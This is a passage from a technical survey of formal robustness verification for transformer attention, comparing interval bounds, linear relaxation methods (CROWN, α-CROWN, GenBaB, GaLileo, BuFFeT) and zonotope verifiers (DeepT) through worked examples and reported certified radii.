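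A barely positive margin guarantees only slightly more than an equal share of the weight, $1/n$, which is small when there are many keys. Guaranteeing 99% of the weight requires a margin of at least $\ln(99(n-1))$, which is about 5.3 for three keys and 11.5 for a thousand.

Trained heads rarely seem to offer such margins. Ataei let every token vector that a head of GPT-2 small reads, including the one at the reading position, move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. Over all heads, five short texts, three reading positions and several radii, only two of 6,480 cases had a certified dominant key. In each case, Ataei's bounds also gave an interval for every attention weight, and the largest ratio of an interval's upper end to its lower end grew quickly with the radius. Its median was about 1.3 when the radius was 0.1% of the vector's length, about 14 at 1%,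 and almost 190 at 2%. Ataei computed the score intervals with semidefinite programming, which takes much more computation than multiplying intervals, so crude bounds on products don't fully explain these results.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so some of the width in a score box may have no effect on attention. Suppose the three scores are $2 + t$, $t$ and $t$, with $t$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The weights are constant, but the score box is the same as in the example with $r = 0.5$, so the analysis still gives 0.576 as the lower bound on the first weight. Certain changes to the query can shift scores together in this way, and a separate interval for each score cannot represent that dependence.

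### The weighted sum

The head's last step multiplies each weight by its value vector and adds the results. Let the three keys have the scalar values 1, 0 and $-1$, so that the output is $a_1 - a_3$. Nominally this is $0.787 - 0.107 = 0.680$. For $r = 0.5$, the interval rule obtains its lower bound from the lowest first weight and the highest third weight:

$$0.576 - 0.245 = 0.331 .$$

The bound is sound, but no choice of scores attains it. Raising the second score lowers both the first and third weights. The first weight therefore reaches its minimum, 0.576, only when the second score is at its maximum, 0.5, and the third weight reaches its maximum, 0.245, only when the second score is at its minimum, $-0.5$. Each weight bound is exact by itself, so the looseness comes entirely from combining them. Sorting the keys by value gives the exact minimum over the score box, 0.364, which is 0.033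 above the bound.

That can change the conclusion. At $r = 1$ the same calculation gives $0.333 - 0.468 = -0.135$. The output can't be negative, because the first score is always at least 1 and the third is at most 1, so the first weight is always at least as large as the third. A verifier that had to prove the output nonnegative would raise a false alarm here.

The error is larger when the values are 11, 10 and 9 instead of 1, 0 and $-1$. The output should simply increase by 10, because the weights sum to one, but interval arithmetic doesn't use that fact. At $r = 0.5$ the lower ends of the three weights add up to only 0.66 and the upper ends to 1.40, so the output interval becomes $[7.14,\ 14.65]$. This is worse than ignoring the scores, since any weighted average of 11, 10 and 9 lies between 9 and 11. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the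 corresponding bound for value vectors that also vary: each output coordinate lies between the smallest lower end and the largest upper end of the value vectors' intervals for that coordinate.

They also show how to enforce the constraint that the weights sum to 1. For the lower bound, every weight starts at its lower end, which accounts for 0.66 of the total in this example. The remaining 0.34 goes first to the key with the lowest value, then to the next lowest, and each weight is filled to its upper end before the next one is raised. The third key goes from 0.042 to 0.245 and the second receives the rest, so the weights are 0.576, 0.179 and 0.245, and the output is 10.331. The upper bound uses the same procedure but fills the key with the highest value first. It gives 10.867, so the interval is again 0.54 wide instead of 7.52.

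For the original values, though, this procedure returns 0.331 again. The three weights above sum to one and each lies within its interval, but no scores in the box produce them. The first score always exceeds the third by at least 1, so the first weight must be at least $e \approx 2.72$ times the third, but here it is only 2.35 times the third. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes the dependence on where zero lies on the value scale, but it doesn't enforce the limits that the scores place on the ratios between the weights.

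If the value vectors vary too, the interval rule pairs each weight with the worst possible value at that position, even if no single version of the token produces both.

### How much trained models lose

Shi and colleagues call interval bound propagation naive and use it as the baseline for their own verifier. More recently, Ataei measured how loose it is on single heads of GPT-2 small, comparing the interval bound on a head's output with the true maximum or, when the query varied, with the largest output a search could find. The median gap was between 5.7 and 19 times the range over which the output moved. With a varying query, reducing the perturbation from 1% of each token vector's length to 0.1% lowered this ratio only from 19 to 7. As in the product example, a smaller perturbation reduces both the gap and the range of the output.

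Zhang and colleagues tested whether a method can prove that the same key keeps the largest weight for every input in a box, which requires less than bounding the output. Each coordinate of every token could move by up to $\epsilon$, which was at most 0.002 on the pretrained models. For these models, they put an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. They also searched for inputs that change the top key. The share of cases in which the search found none is an upper limit on the share that any sound method could prove.

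| Model and layer | $\epsilon$ | Proved with intervals | Search found no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic transformer, first layer | 0.02 | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 10.7% | 90.9% |

In the first layers, intervals prove well over half of what might be provable. In GPT-2 small, the proved share roughly halves from the first layer to the second, although attention in the second layer appears slightly more stable in the search. By then the intervals have passed through a full layer, and each operation has added slack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to interval arithmetic discarding the correlations between queries and keys.

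The slack also depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it. Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimize a mixture of the ordinary loss and the interval bound on the worst-case loss, starting with small boxes and enlarging them as training progressed. They also inserted a trainable layer before the first box so that the network could learn to arrange the vectors of similar words in a shape that a box fits closely.

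On film reviews, the resulting models kept 75% accuracy under adversarially chosen word substitutions, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on extra examples with substituted words. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which one of the models used attention, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71% respectively. None of these models was a transformer, and the gains required training with the interval bound in the objective, so the results provide little evidence about how well intervals would work on an existing model such as GPT-2.

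## Linear relaxation: the first transformer verifier and its successors

Much of the slack in interval bounds arises because separate intervals don't record when two quantities depend on the same input. Linear relaxation preserves part of this dependence by bounding every number in the network between two linear functions, so that terms from the same input can cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed the approach for feed-forward networks in 2018 under the name CROWN. In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended it to attention and presented the result as the first verification method for transformers.

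### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Suppose $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The graph of ReLU bends at 0, so no single line matches it, but two lines enclose it:

$$x \;\le\; h \;\le\; \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is sound. Shi and colleagues use slope 1 if the range of $x$ extends at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise.

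Suppose the network then computes $h - x$, which lies in $[0,1]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts $[-1,1]$ from $[0,1]$ and gets $[-1,2]$. The lines give a lower bound of $x - x = 0$ and an upper bound of $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 - x = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x$, which is at most 1. Both bounds are exact because the verifier combines the $x$ terms before it substitutes any numbers.

Back-substitution applies linear bounds across a whole network. The verifier starts with the quantity to be bounded, such as the margin between two classes, and writes it as a linear function of the neurons in the previous layer. It then replaces each of those neurons with a linear bound in terms of the layer before that. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower bound of each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each neuron with a negative one. Multiplications by fixed weights need no relaxation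 because they are already linear.

The process ends at the input with a bound of the form $A x + c$. Over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input $x_0$, this is never less than

$$A x_0 + c - \epsilon \,\lVert A \rVert_q , \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1,$$

where $p$ identifies the norm that defines the ball. For a Euclidean ball, $\lVert A \rVert_q$ is the ordinary length of $A$. For a box, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If several words can change, the verifier subtracts one such term for each.

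The verifier needs a numerical range for a nonlinear operation's input before it can draw the lines for that operation. It gets each range by treating the input as a temporary output and running the same procedure on it, so it works through the network from the first layer to the last.

### Planes for products

A score is a sum of products in which both factors vary. The surface $z = xy$ has the shape of a saddle, and Shi and colleagues enclose it between two planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then

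$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

The lower bound follows from $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, which holds because neither factor can be negative. Expanding this inequality and isolating $xy$ gives the plane. The upper bound follows in the same way from $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$. Each product equals the gap between the surface and its plane, so each plane touches the surface along two edges of the rectangle. The gap is largest at the corner opposite the one where those edges meet, where it equals the rectangle's area. Shi and colleagues prove that no other sound plane leaves less volume between it and the surface.

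In the earlier example of a token that attends to itself, $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$ with $e$ in $[-1,1]$. The product lies in $[3,4]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[1,9]$. Since $q$ and $k$ both lie in $[1,3]$, the planes are

$$q + k - 1 \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 3q + k - 3 .$$

Substituting for $q$ and $k$ turns the lower plane into the constant 3 and the upper plane into $5 + 2e$, so the product lies in $[3,7]$. The lower bound is exact, and the upper bound is 3 too high instead of 5.

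The improvement is much larger for small perturbations. With $e$ in $[-r,r]$, the planes give $[4 - r^2,\ 4 + 3r^2]$. The upper bound exceeds the true maximum by $3r^2$, compared with $4r + r^2$ for intervals, so the excess shrinks as fast as the true range. For $r = 0.01$, the product varies by 0.0001, and its bounds are 0.0004 apart instead of 0.08. For the 64-coordinate score in GPT-2 small, the same calculation gives an interval of length 0.0032 instead of 0.64.

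### Softmax in four steps

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. They considered bounding the quotient directly, but a simple formula is hard to find because the bounding plane can come closest to the quotient's surface in the interior of the input rectangle instead of at a corner.

1. The exponential curves upward, so the line through its two ends lies above it and any tangent lies below it. They take the tangent at the midpoint of the score's range if they can.
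2. Adding the linear bounds for all the exponentials gives linear bounds for the denominator.
3. The reciprocal of a positive number also curves upward. It again gets the line through its ends as the upper bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the lower bound.
4. The product planes combine the exponential with the reciprocal to bound the attention weight.

A second use of the planes multiplies the weight by the value vector.

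Step 3 fails if the lower bound on the denominator reaches zero. A tangent to the exponential at the point $d$ crosses zero at $d - 1$, so Shi and colleagues cap $d$ slightly below $l + 1$, where $l$ is the lowest possible score. The cap has no effect while the score's range is narrower than about 2. For a score in $[0,4]$, it moves the tangent point from 2 to 0.99. The lower bound on the exponential at a score of 4 is then 10.8, compared with a true value of 54.6.

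The example from the previous section shows how the precision depends on the score width. The three scores are 2, 0 and 0, and each can vary independently by $r$. The following are bounds on the first attention weight:

| $r$ | Exact range | Separate interval rules | Linear relaxation in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | [0.770, 0.803] | [0.712, 0.870] | [0.768, 0.812] |
| 0.5 | [0.576, 0.909] | [0.290, 2.14] | [0.450, 2.22] |

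Linear relaxation is close to exact at the smaller perturbation. At the larger one, its upper bound is slightly worse than that of the interval rules, and both bounds are useless because they exceed 1, the largest value a weight can take. The relaxation becomes loose because each step computes its lines from a range that earlier steps have already made too wide. The exact formula for a single weight would give an upper bound of 0.909, but this bound is a constant, so it would discard the dependence on the input that the rest of the method uses.

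### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

A verifier can also propagate linear bounds forward. For every neuron, it keeps a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the network's input, and it computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer. This takes less computation than back-substitution but usually gives looser bounds.

To see why, suppose the next layer in the ReLU example contains two neurons that both copy $h$, and the network then subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. The forward pass has the same bounds for each copy, $x$ below and $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$ above. It subtracts the lower bound of one copy from the upper bound of the other, and vice versa, which gives $[-1,1]$. The backward pass first rewrites the difference as $h - h = 0$, so it needs no relaxation. Real networks rarely contain exact copies, but many of their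 neurons combine the same earlier neurons with weights of different signs. Shi and colleagues show that the forward pass multiplies the gap between the two bounds by the absolute values of the weights. The backward pass keeps the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

The backward pass takes a lot of computation for attention because every position depends on every other. With $n$ positions and $m$ operations in sequence, it needs on the order of $m^2 n^2$ coefficient matrices. The forward pass needs only about $mn$ because it expresses each bound in terms of the perturbed words alone, so it takes the least computation when few words can change.

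Shi and colleagues use the forward pass inside attention and the backward pass everywhere else. When back-substitution reaches the nearest earlier attention layer, it inserts that layer's stored bounds. These are already functions of the input, so back-substitution can stop there. This reduces the number of matrices to about $m^2 n$.

They compared the three variants on models with hidden sizes a quarter as large as in their main experiments, since the fully backward method was too slow for the full-sized ones. These are average certified radii for one perturbed word with the Euclidean norm:

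| Data | Forward only | Backward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.599 in 12.4 s | 0.947 in 140.4 s | 0.946 in 26.0 s |
| SST | 0.366 in 12.6 s | 0.439 in 178.8 s | 0.439 in 24.3 s |

The mixed pass was more than five times as fast as the backward pass on Yelp and more than seven times as fast on SST, with almost no loss in radius.

### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments used business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), each labeled positive or negative. Shi and colleagues trained their own models with one to three layers, four attention heads per layer, and hidden sizes of 256 in attention and 512 in the feed-forward parts. They excluded pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

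For each model they took 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, perturbed one word at a time, and averaged the certified radii. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the prediction. The distance to that word is an upper limit on the true radius. These are the averages for the Euclidean norm:

| Data and layers | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
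|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1E-4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2E-7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1E-10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7E-4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8E-7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7E-10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, each extra layer reduces the certified radius by a factor of at least 300. With linear relaxation the factor is between 1.4 and 3.2, which is far smaller but still compounds. On Yelp, the radius certified by linear relaxation falls from 48% of the upper limit with one layer to 7% with three. The upper limit hardly changes, so there is no sign that the deeper networks are less robust.

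The remaining gap may overstate the slack, because the search considers only real words and a point between words might change the prediction at a smaller distance. The true radius lies between the two columns, but the experiment doesn't show where.

The radii that linear relaxation certifies also depend on the norm, because the method uses the shape of the ball. An interval analysis replaces every ball with the box around it, so it certifies the same radius for all three norms that Shi and colleagues tested. For the one-layer Yelp model, linear relaxation certified an average radius of 0.483 in the Euclidean norm, 0.043 when every coordinate can move by the full radius, and 1.809 when the radius limits the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. If two words can change at once, the Euclidean radii on Yelp are 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers, on sentences of at most 16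 words.

Shi and colleagues also made the models easier to verify by removing a division from layer normalization, which normally subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is computed from the squares of the coordinates' deviations from the mean. If a deviation can be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is 0. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be tiny, and dividing by it produces very large upper bounds.

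For the one-layer Yelp model with standard normalization, the average certified radius was 0.019, or 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division (91.7% and 91.5%), so removing it sacrifices little accuracy if one can train a new model, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to verify an existing one.

Shi and colleagues also compared the radii with SST's human sentiment labels for individual words, to check whether words with a small certified radius, relative to the length of their vectors, were the emotionally charged ones. Across 100 sentences, the word with the smallest radius was on average 0.57 points from neutral, out of a maximum of 2. The word with the largest gradient, a common measure of importance, averaged 0.47. The difference was clearer for the words ranked least important, which averaged 0.01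 points from neutral by certified radius and 0.40 by gradient. The certified radii therefore gave a sensible ranking of words for a one-layer model, even though they understate the true radii.

### Better slopes and smaller ranges

The rule for ReLU's lower slope minimizes the area between the lines, but the slope that gives the best final bound depends on how later layers use the neuron. In the ReLU example, the lower line can be $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the network outputs $h$, the lower bound is $-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ is best. If it outputs $h - x$, the lower bound is $-(1 - \alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ is best.

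In 2021, Xu and colleagues published a method now known as α-CROWN, which treats these slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes the final bound, uses gradients to adjust the slopes to raise that bound, and repeats. Every slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best one found so far.

When no slope is good enough, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the range of one neuron into two parts and computes new bounds for each. These bounds are tighter because the lines fit more closely over shorter ranges. If both parts pass, the property holds for the whole range. If one fails, the verifier splits it again. The obvious place to split a ReLU is 0, since it is linear on each side, but products, exponentials and most other functions have no such point.

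Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, presented GenBaB, which also handles these functions. Before verifying any inputs, it tries many ranges for each kind of nonlinearity, finds the split for each one that leaves the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds, and stores it in a table. During verification, it looks up the nearest stored range. To decide which neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed.

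In the product example, splitting the range of $q$ at 2 separates negative from positive values of $e$. On the negative side the upper plane is still $5 + 2e$, but $e$ is now at most 0, so the bound is 5. On the positive side $q$ is at least 2, the upper plane becomes $3q + 2k - 6 = 4 + e$, and the bound is again 5. One split reduces the upper bound from 7 to 5, and further splits would bring it closer to 4. The bound on the negative side needs the condition $e \le 0$ as well as the new range for $q$, and GenBaB includes such conditions through Lagrange multipliers.

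However, each round of splitting can double the number of cases. GenBaB processes many of them in parallel on a graphics processor and stops at a time limit. Its largest reported gain was on a small feed-forward network with sine activations, where the share of verified cases rose from 4% to 60%. Shi, Jin and colleagues also applied it to Vision Transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, and report that it generally outperforms earlier verifiers. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

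### Softmax in one step

In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the slack in transformer verification to the way Shi and colleagues split up the softmax. They proposed bounding each attention weight directly by a linear function of all the scores. Naively extending existing rules to do this would require up to $3^n$ cases for $n$ scores, because the weight can curve upward, downward or both ways along each score.

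GaLileo avoids this by building its lower bound from the corner of the score box where the weight is smallest. The bound equals the exact weight at that corner and changes linearly with each score. To choose the slope for one score, GaLileo holds the others at the corner and takes the smaller of the weight's rate of change there and its average rate of change along the edge of the box. The upper bound uses the corner where the weight is largest.

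As published, however, these slopes don't always give a sound bound. One counterexample has two keys, with the first score in $[0,1]$ and the second in $[-1,0]$. The first weight is smallest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Along each edge from that corner, the initial rate of change is 0.25 and the average rate is 0.231, so GaLileo uses 0.231 for both slopes. When the scores reach 1 and $-1$, its "lower" bound is $0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962$, but the true weight is only 0.881. The weight rises more slowly once both scores have moved, and slopes measured along one edge at a time don't account for this. The paper's general theorem instead uses the smallest rate of change along each edge, but its bound here, 0.893, is also too high.

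Unless the implementation differs from the published formula, GaLileo's radii aren't certified in the strict sense, and some of its improvement may come from excluding behaviour that can really occur. With that reservation, the reported radii were larger than those of Shi and colleagues' method in nearly every comparison, with similar running times. These are averages for one perturbed word with the Euclidean norm and a hidden size of 128:

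| Data and layers | Shi and colleagues' method | GaLileo | Time per word, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | about 6 s |
| SST, 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | about 16 s |
| SST, 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | about 53 s |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | about 6 s |
| Yelp, 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 22 to 27 s |

The paper's headline improvement is up to 3.24 times, but the largest ratio in its main comparison is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model, and most ratios lie between 1 and 1.7. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also perturbed several words at once, choosing those with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, the Euclidean radius fell from 0.149 for two words to 0.047 for five.

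### Two planes for each product

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, returned to the products of queries and keys. Shi and colleagues' proof had already shown that each product has a second pair of planes that leave just as little volume, and they had simply used the first. The second pair touches the saddle along the other edges of the rectangle:

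$$u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y .$$

At every point, the lower of the two upper planes is the better bound. Using both would produce a bent surface, though, and the number of combinations would grow exponentially as the verifier carried them through the network. Liu and colleagues noticed that the minimum of two numbers can be written with a ReLU:

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

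They can therefore use existing relaxations of ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line $\alpha(a - b)$ gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b ,$$

a weighted average of the two planes. This is a single plane again, and it is sound for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$ it is Shi and colleagues' plane, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the other one. The lower planes combine in the same way.

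In the product example, the upper planes are $5 + 2e$ and $5 - 2e$. Each reaches 7 at one end of the range, but their average is 5 everywhere, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$ tightens the bounds from $[3,7]$ to $[3,5]$. This matches what a single split achieved, without doubling the number of cases. For $e$ in $[-r,r]$, the slack in the upper bound falls from $3r^2$ to $r^2$.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways to choose $\alpha$. The first, r-BuFFeT, applies the area rule for ReLU, so it always selects one of the two original planes. The second, o-BuFFeT, optimizes all the $\alpha$ values together, as α-CROWN does for the slopes of real ReLUs. They ran both on ten models, with 140 verification tasks for each. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp. These had eight heads, a hidden size of 512 and no division in layer normalization. The other two were versions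 of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers and twelve heads per layer. In each task one word could change, and the radius limited the sum of the coordinate changes.

With one layer, the new methods performed about as well as the baseline, Shi and colleagues' method, but their advantage grew with depth. On six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the improvement reached about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. The area rule gave a smaller radius than the baseline in a few tasks, and the optimized version in only one.

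The optimization is expensive, since each step requires a new pass through the network:

| Model | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 175 s |

These are average times to find a certified radius. Across all the models, o-BuFFeT took 33 to 97 times as long as the baseline, and this ratio did not clearly increase with depth. In one of the tasks Liu and colleagues examined in detail, the baseline failed to prove robustness at a given radius, while o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps. In another, o-BuFFeT started from random values of $\alpha$ and needed about 600 steps just to match the baseline.

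A smaller experiment held the radius fixed and compared the lower bounds on the margin between the classes. On a three-layer SST model, o-BuFFeT improved this bound by 0.46% on average. Wei and colleagues' convex bound on the softmax improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. So at least in this test, tightening the softmax bounds helped more than tightening the planes for the products, although neither made much difference.

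### Models within reach

Linear relaxation now produces nonzero radii for text classifiers with up to 12 layers and for TinyBERT. The 12-layer models are narrow, with hidden sizes of at most 512 and feed-forward layers of 128 neurons, and their radii are very small. On SST at a hidden size of 128, the baseline's Euclidean radius is about 90 times smaller with 12 layers than with three. For the six-layer models and TinyBERT, computing one radius takes seconds with fixed planes and minutes with optimized ones.

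Verification is harder for images. Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied GaLileo to Vision Transformers with a hidden size of 64, trained to recognize handwritten digits. When every coordinate could move by the full radius, the average certified radius was 0.00068 for two layers and 0.00001 for four.

The text models in these experiments are all classifiers, not language models that generate text, and every position in them can attend to every other. Apart from TinyBERT, the researchers who built on Shi and colleagues' work trained their text models specifically for the experiments. The equations would also apply to a larger network, but the slack would grow with each layer. Better slopes and planes reduce the slack, but relaxing each operation separately leaves some that no choice of slopes can remove.

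## Zonotopes: keeping track of shared causes of variation

Linear relaxation doesn't record what caused the gap between a number's lower and upper bounds, so a forward pass counts the same gap twice if it affects two numbers. A zonotope gives each source of uncertainty its own symbol, which appears in the expression for every number that depends on that source. When the analysis combines these numbers, the terms they share can cancel.

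### Noise symbols

A zonotope writes every quantity in the form

$$x = c + b_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + b_m\varepsilon_m, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1 .$$

The number $c$ is the centre, and the $\varepsilon_i$ are noise symbols, unknowns that all quantities in the network share. To find a lower bound, *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) sets $\varepsilon_i$ to $-1$ where its coefficient is positive and to $1$ where it is negative. The range of $x$ is therefore $c$ plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients.

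A number in $[0,1]$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$, and subtracting it from itself gives 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$. The analysis computes any linear map exactly by applying it to the centre and to each column of coefficients. When an attention head multiplies a token by its query and key matrices, the resulting zonotope therefore describes exactly which queries can occur with which keys. Separate intervals for the queries and keys can't represent this.

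The analyst can also fix some of the symbols and move their contribution into the centre, an operation that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines. If $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$, fixing $e$ at 0.5 gives $q = 2.5$ and $k = 1.5$, values that $q$ and $k$ can take together.

Nonlinear operations need an approximation, and its error becomes a new symbol. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, did this for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid in a verifier called DeepZ. For $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the graph lies between the parallel lines $\tfrac12 x$ and $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$, so

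$$h = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is a new noise symbol. In the earlier example of two neurons that both copy $h$, $\eta$ cancels and their difference is exactly 0, which linear relaxation finds only by back-substitution.

The disadvantage is that the two lines must be parallel. Linear relaxation can combine the same upper line with a lower line of slope 0, which proves that $h$ is never negative, whereas the zonotope proves only that $h \geq -0.5$. Neither method is always tighter.

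### Balls as well as boxes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues extended zonotopes to attention in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). Their verifier, DeepT, carries one zonotope forward through the whole network, using transfer functions for the dot product and the softmax.

Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, so they describe a box. The robustness problem often uses a Euclidean ball instead, or a ball in which $\epsilon$ limits the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds a second group of symbols $\varphi$ that have to stay within such a ball together:

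$$x = c + \sum_i a_i\varphi_i + \sum_j b_j\varepsilon_j, \qquad \lVert\varphi\rVert_p \le 1, \quad -1 \le \varepsilon_j \le 1 .$$

The range of $x$ is then $c \pm (\lVert a\rVert_q + \lVert b\rVert_1)$, where $\tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1$. Linear relaxation uses the same dual norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ at the input. The $\varphi$ symbols represent the perturbation of the tokens, and ordinary symbols represent the approximation errors that accumulate later.

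A box of radius $\epsilon$ around 128 token coordinates allows their sum to change by up to $128\epsilon$. A Euclidean ball of the same radius allows only $\sqrt{128}\,\epsilon$, about $11.3\epsilon$, and limiting the sum of the absolute changes to $\epsilon$ allows only $\epsilon$. A classical zonotope would have to enclose either of these last two sets in a larger flat-sided shape, or use many more symbols for a closer fit.

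### Two rules for products

Multiplying two zonotope expressions gives three kinds of terms:

$$\Bigl(c + \sum_i b_i\varepsilon_i\Bigr)\Bigl(c' + \sum_j b'_j\varepsilon_j\Bigr) = cc' + \sum_i (c\,b'_i + c'b_i)\,\varepsilon_i + \sum_{i,j} b_i b'_j\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j .$$

The constant and linear terms already have the right form. The analysis must enclose the products of symbols in an interval, then add the interval's midpoint to the centre and use its half-length as the coefficient of a new symbol.

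For $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$, the linear terms $2e$ and $-2e$ cancel, so the product is $4 - e^2$. A crude bound that uses only the fact that $e \cdot e$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ gives $[3,5]$. Since a square can't be negative, $e^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, which gives the exact range $[3,4]$. Intervals gave $[1,9]$, and the planes of the first transformer verifier gave $[3,7]$. Even the crude zonotope rule matches the $[3,5]$ that Liu and colleagues obtained by averaging two planes, and it has no parameter to tune.

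With $e$ in $[-r,r]$, the crude rule gives $[4-r^2,\ 4+r^2]$. For the 64-coordinate score in GPT-2 small with $r = 0.01$, the resulting interval has length 0.0016. The true length is 0.0008. Earlier, intervals gave 0.64 and single planes gave 0.0032.

DeepT has a fast and a precise version of the dot product, which bound these leftover terms differently. The fast version uses norms of the coefficients, without multiplying out the pairs of symbols. The precise version first adds up the coefficients of each pair of ordinary symbols over all coordinates, then bounds squares by $[0,1]$ and products of different symbols by $[-1,1]$.

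Collecting like terms before bounding them can help even where knowing the sign of a square doesn't. In the example where the query and the key are both $2 + e$, the product is $4 + 4e + e^2$. Add a second coordinate whose product is $4 - e^2$, and the squares cancel, so the dot product is exactly $8 + 4e$, with range $[4,12]$. Bounding the two squares separately adds an error of up to 2 in each direction and gives $[2,14]$. The precise rule takes more time because doubling the number of ordinary symbols gives it about four times as many pairs to handle, while the fast rule's work only doubles.

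### Softmax through score differences

DeepT computes the softmax as $a_j = 1/(1 + \sum_{l\neq j} e^{s_l - s_j})$, the form that gave the exact interval for a single weight. The subtractions and the sum are exact for zonotopes, so only the exponentials and the reciprocal need an approximation. This form also avoids the multiplication that ends the four-step computation in the first transformer verifier.

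The benefit is clearest when all scores shift by the same amount. In the earlier example with the scores $2+t$, $t$ and $t$, where $t$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the first weight is always 0.787, but separate score intervals give $[0.576, 0.909]$. Linear relaxation in four steps keeps the scores as functions of $t$, but it approximates each exponential before forming the quotient, and its bounds here are 0.51 and 2.12. In a zonotope, subtracting the first score from each of the others cancels $t$ and leaves the constant $-2$, which gives the exact weight of 0.787.

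A change in the query shifts all the scores equally to the extent that the keys have a common component in the direction of the change. The cancellation is only partial when both queries and keys vary, because each score then includes the nonlinear remainder of its own query-key product, represented by a separate new noise symbol.

When the scores vary independently, zonotopes give mixed results. The following bounds are for the scores 2, 0 and 0, each of which can move by $r$. Those in the zonotope column come from enclosing each exponential and the reciprocal between parallel lines, with tangent points chosen to keep every enclosure nonnegative.

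| Weight and $r$ | Exact range | Linear relaxation in four steps | Zonotope with score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.05 | [0.770, 0.803] | [0.768, 0.812] | [0.769, 0.804] |
| First, 0.5 | [0.576, 0.909] | [0.450, 2.22] | [0.519, 0.997] |
| Third, 0.5 | [0.042, 0.245] | [0.028, 0.344] | [0.0001, 0.923] |

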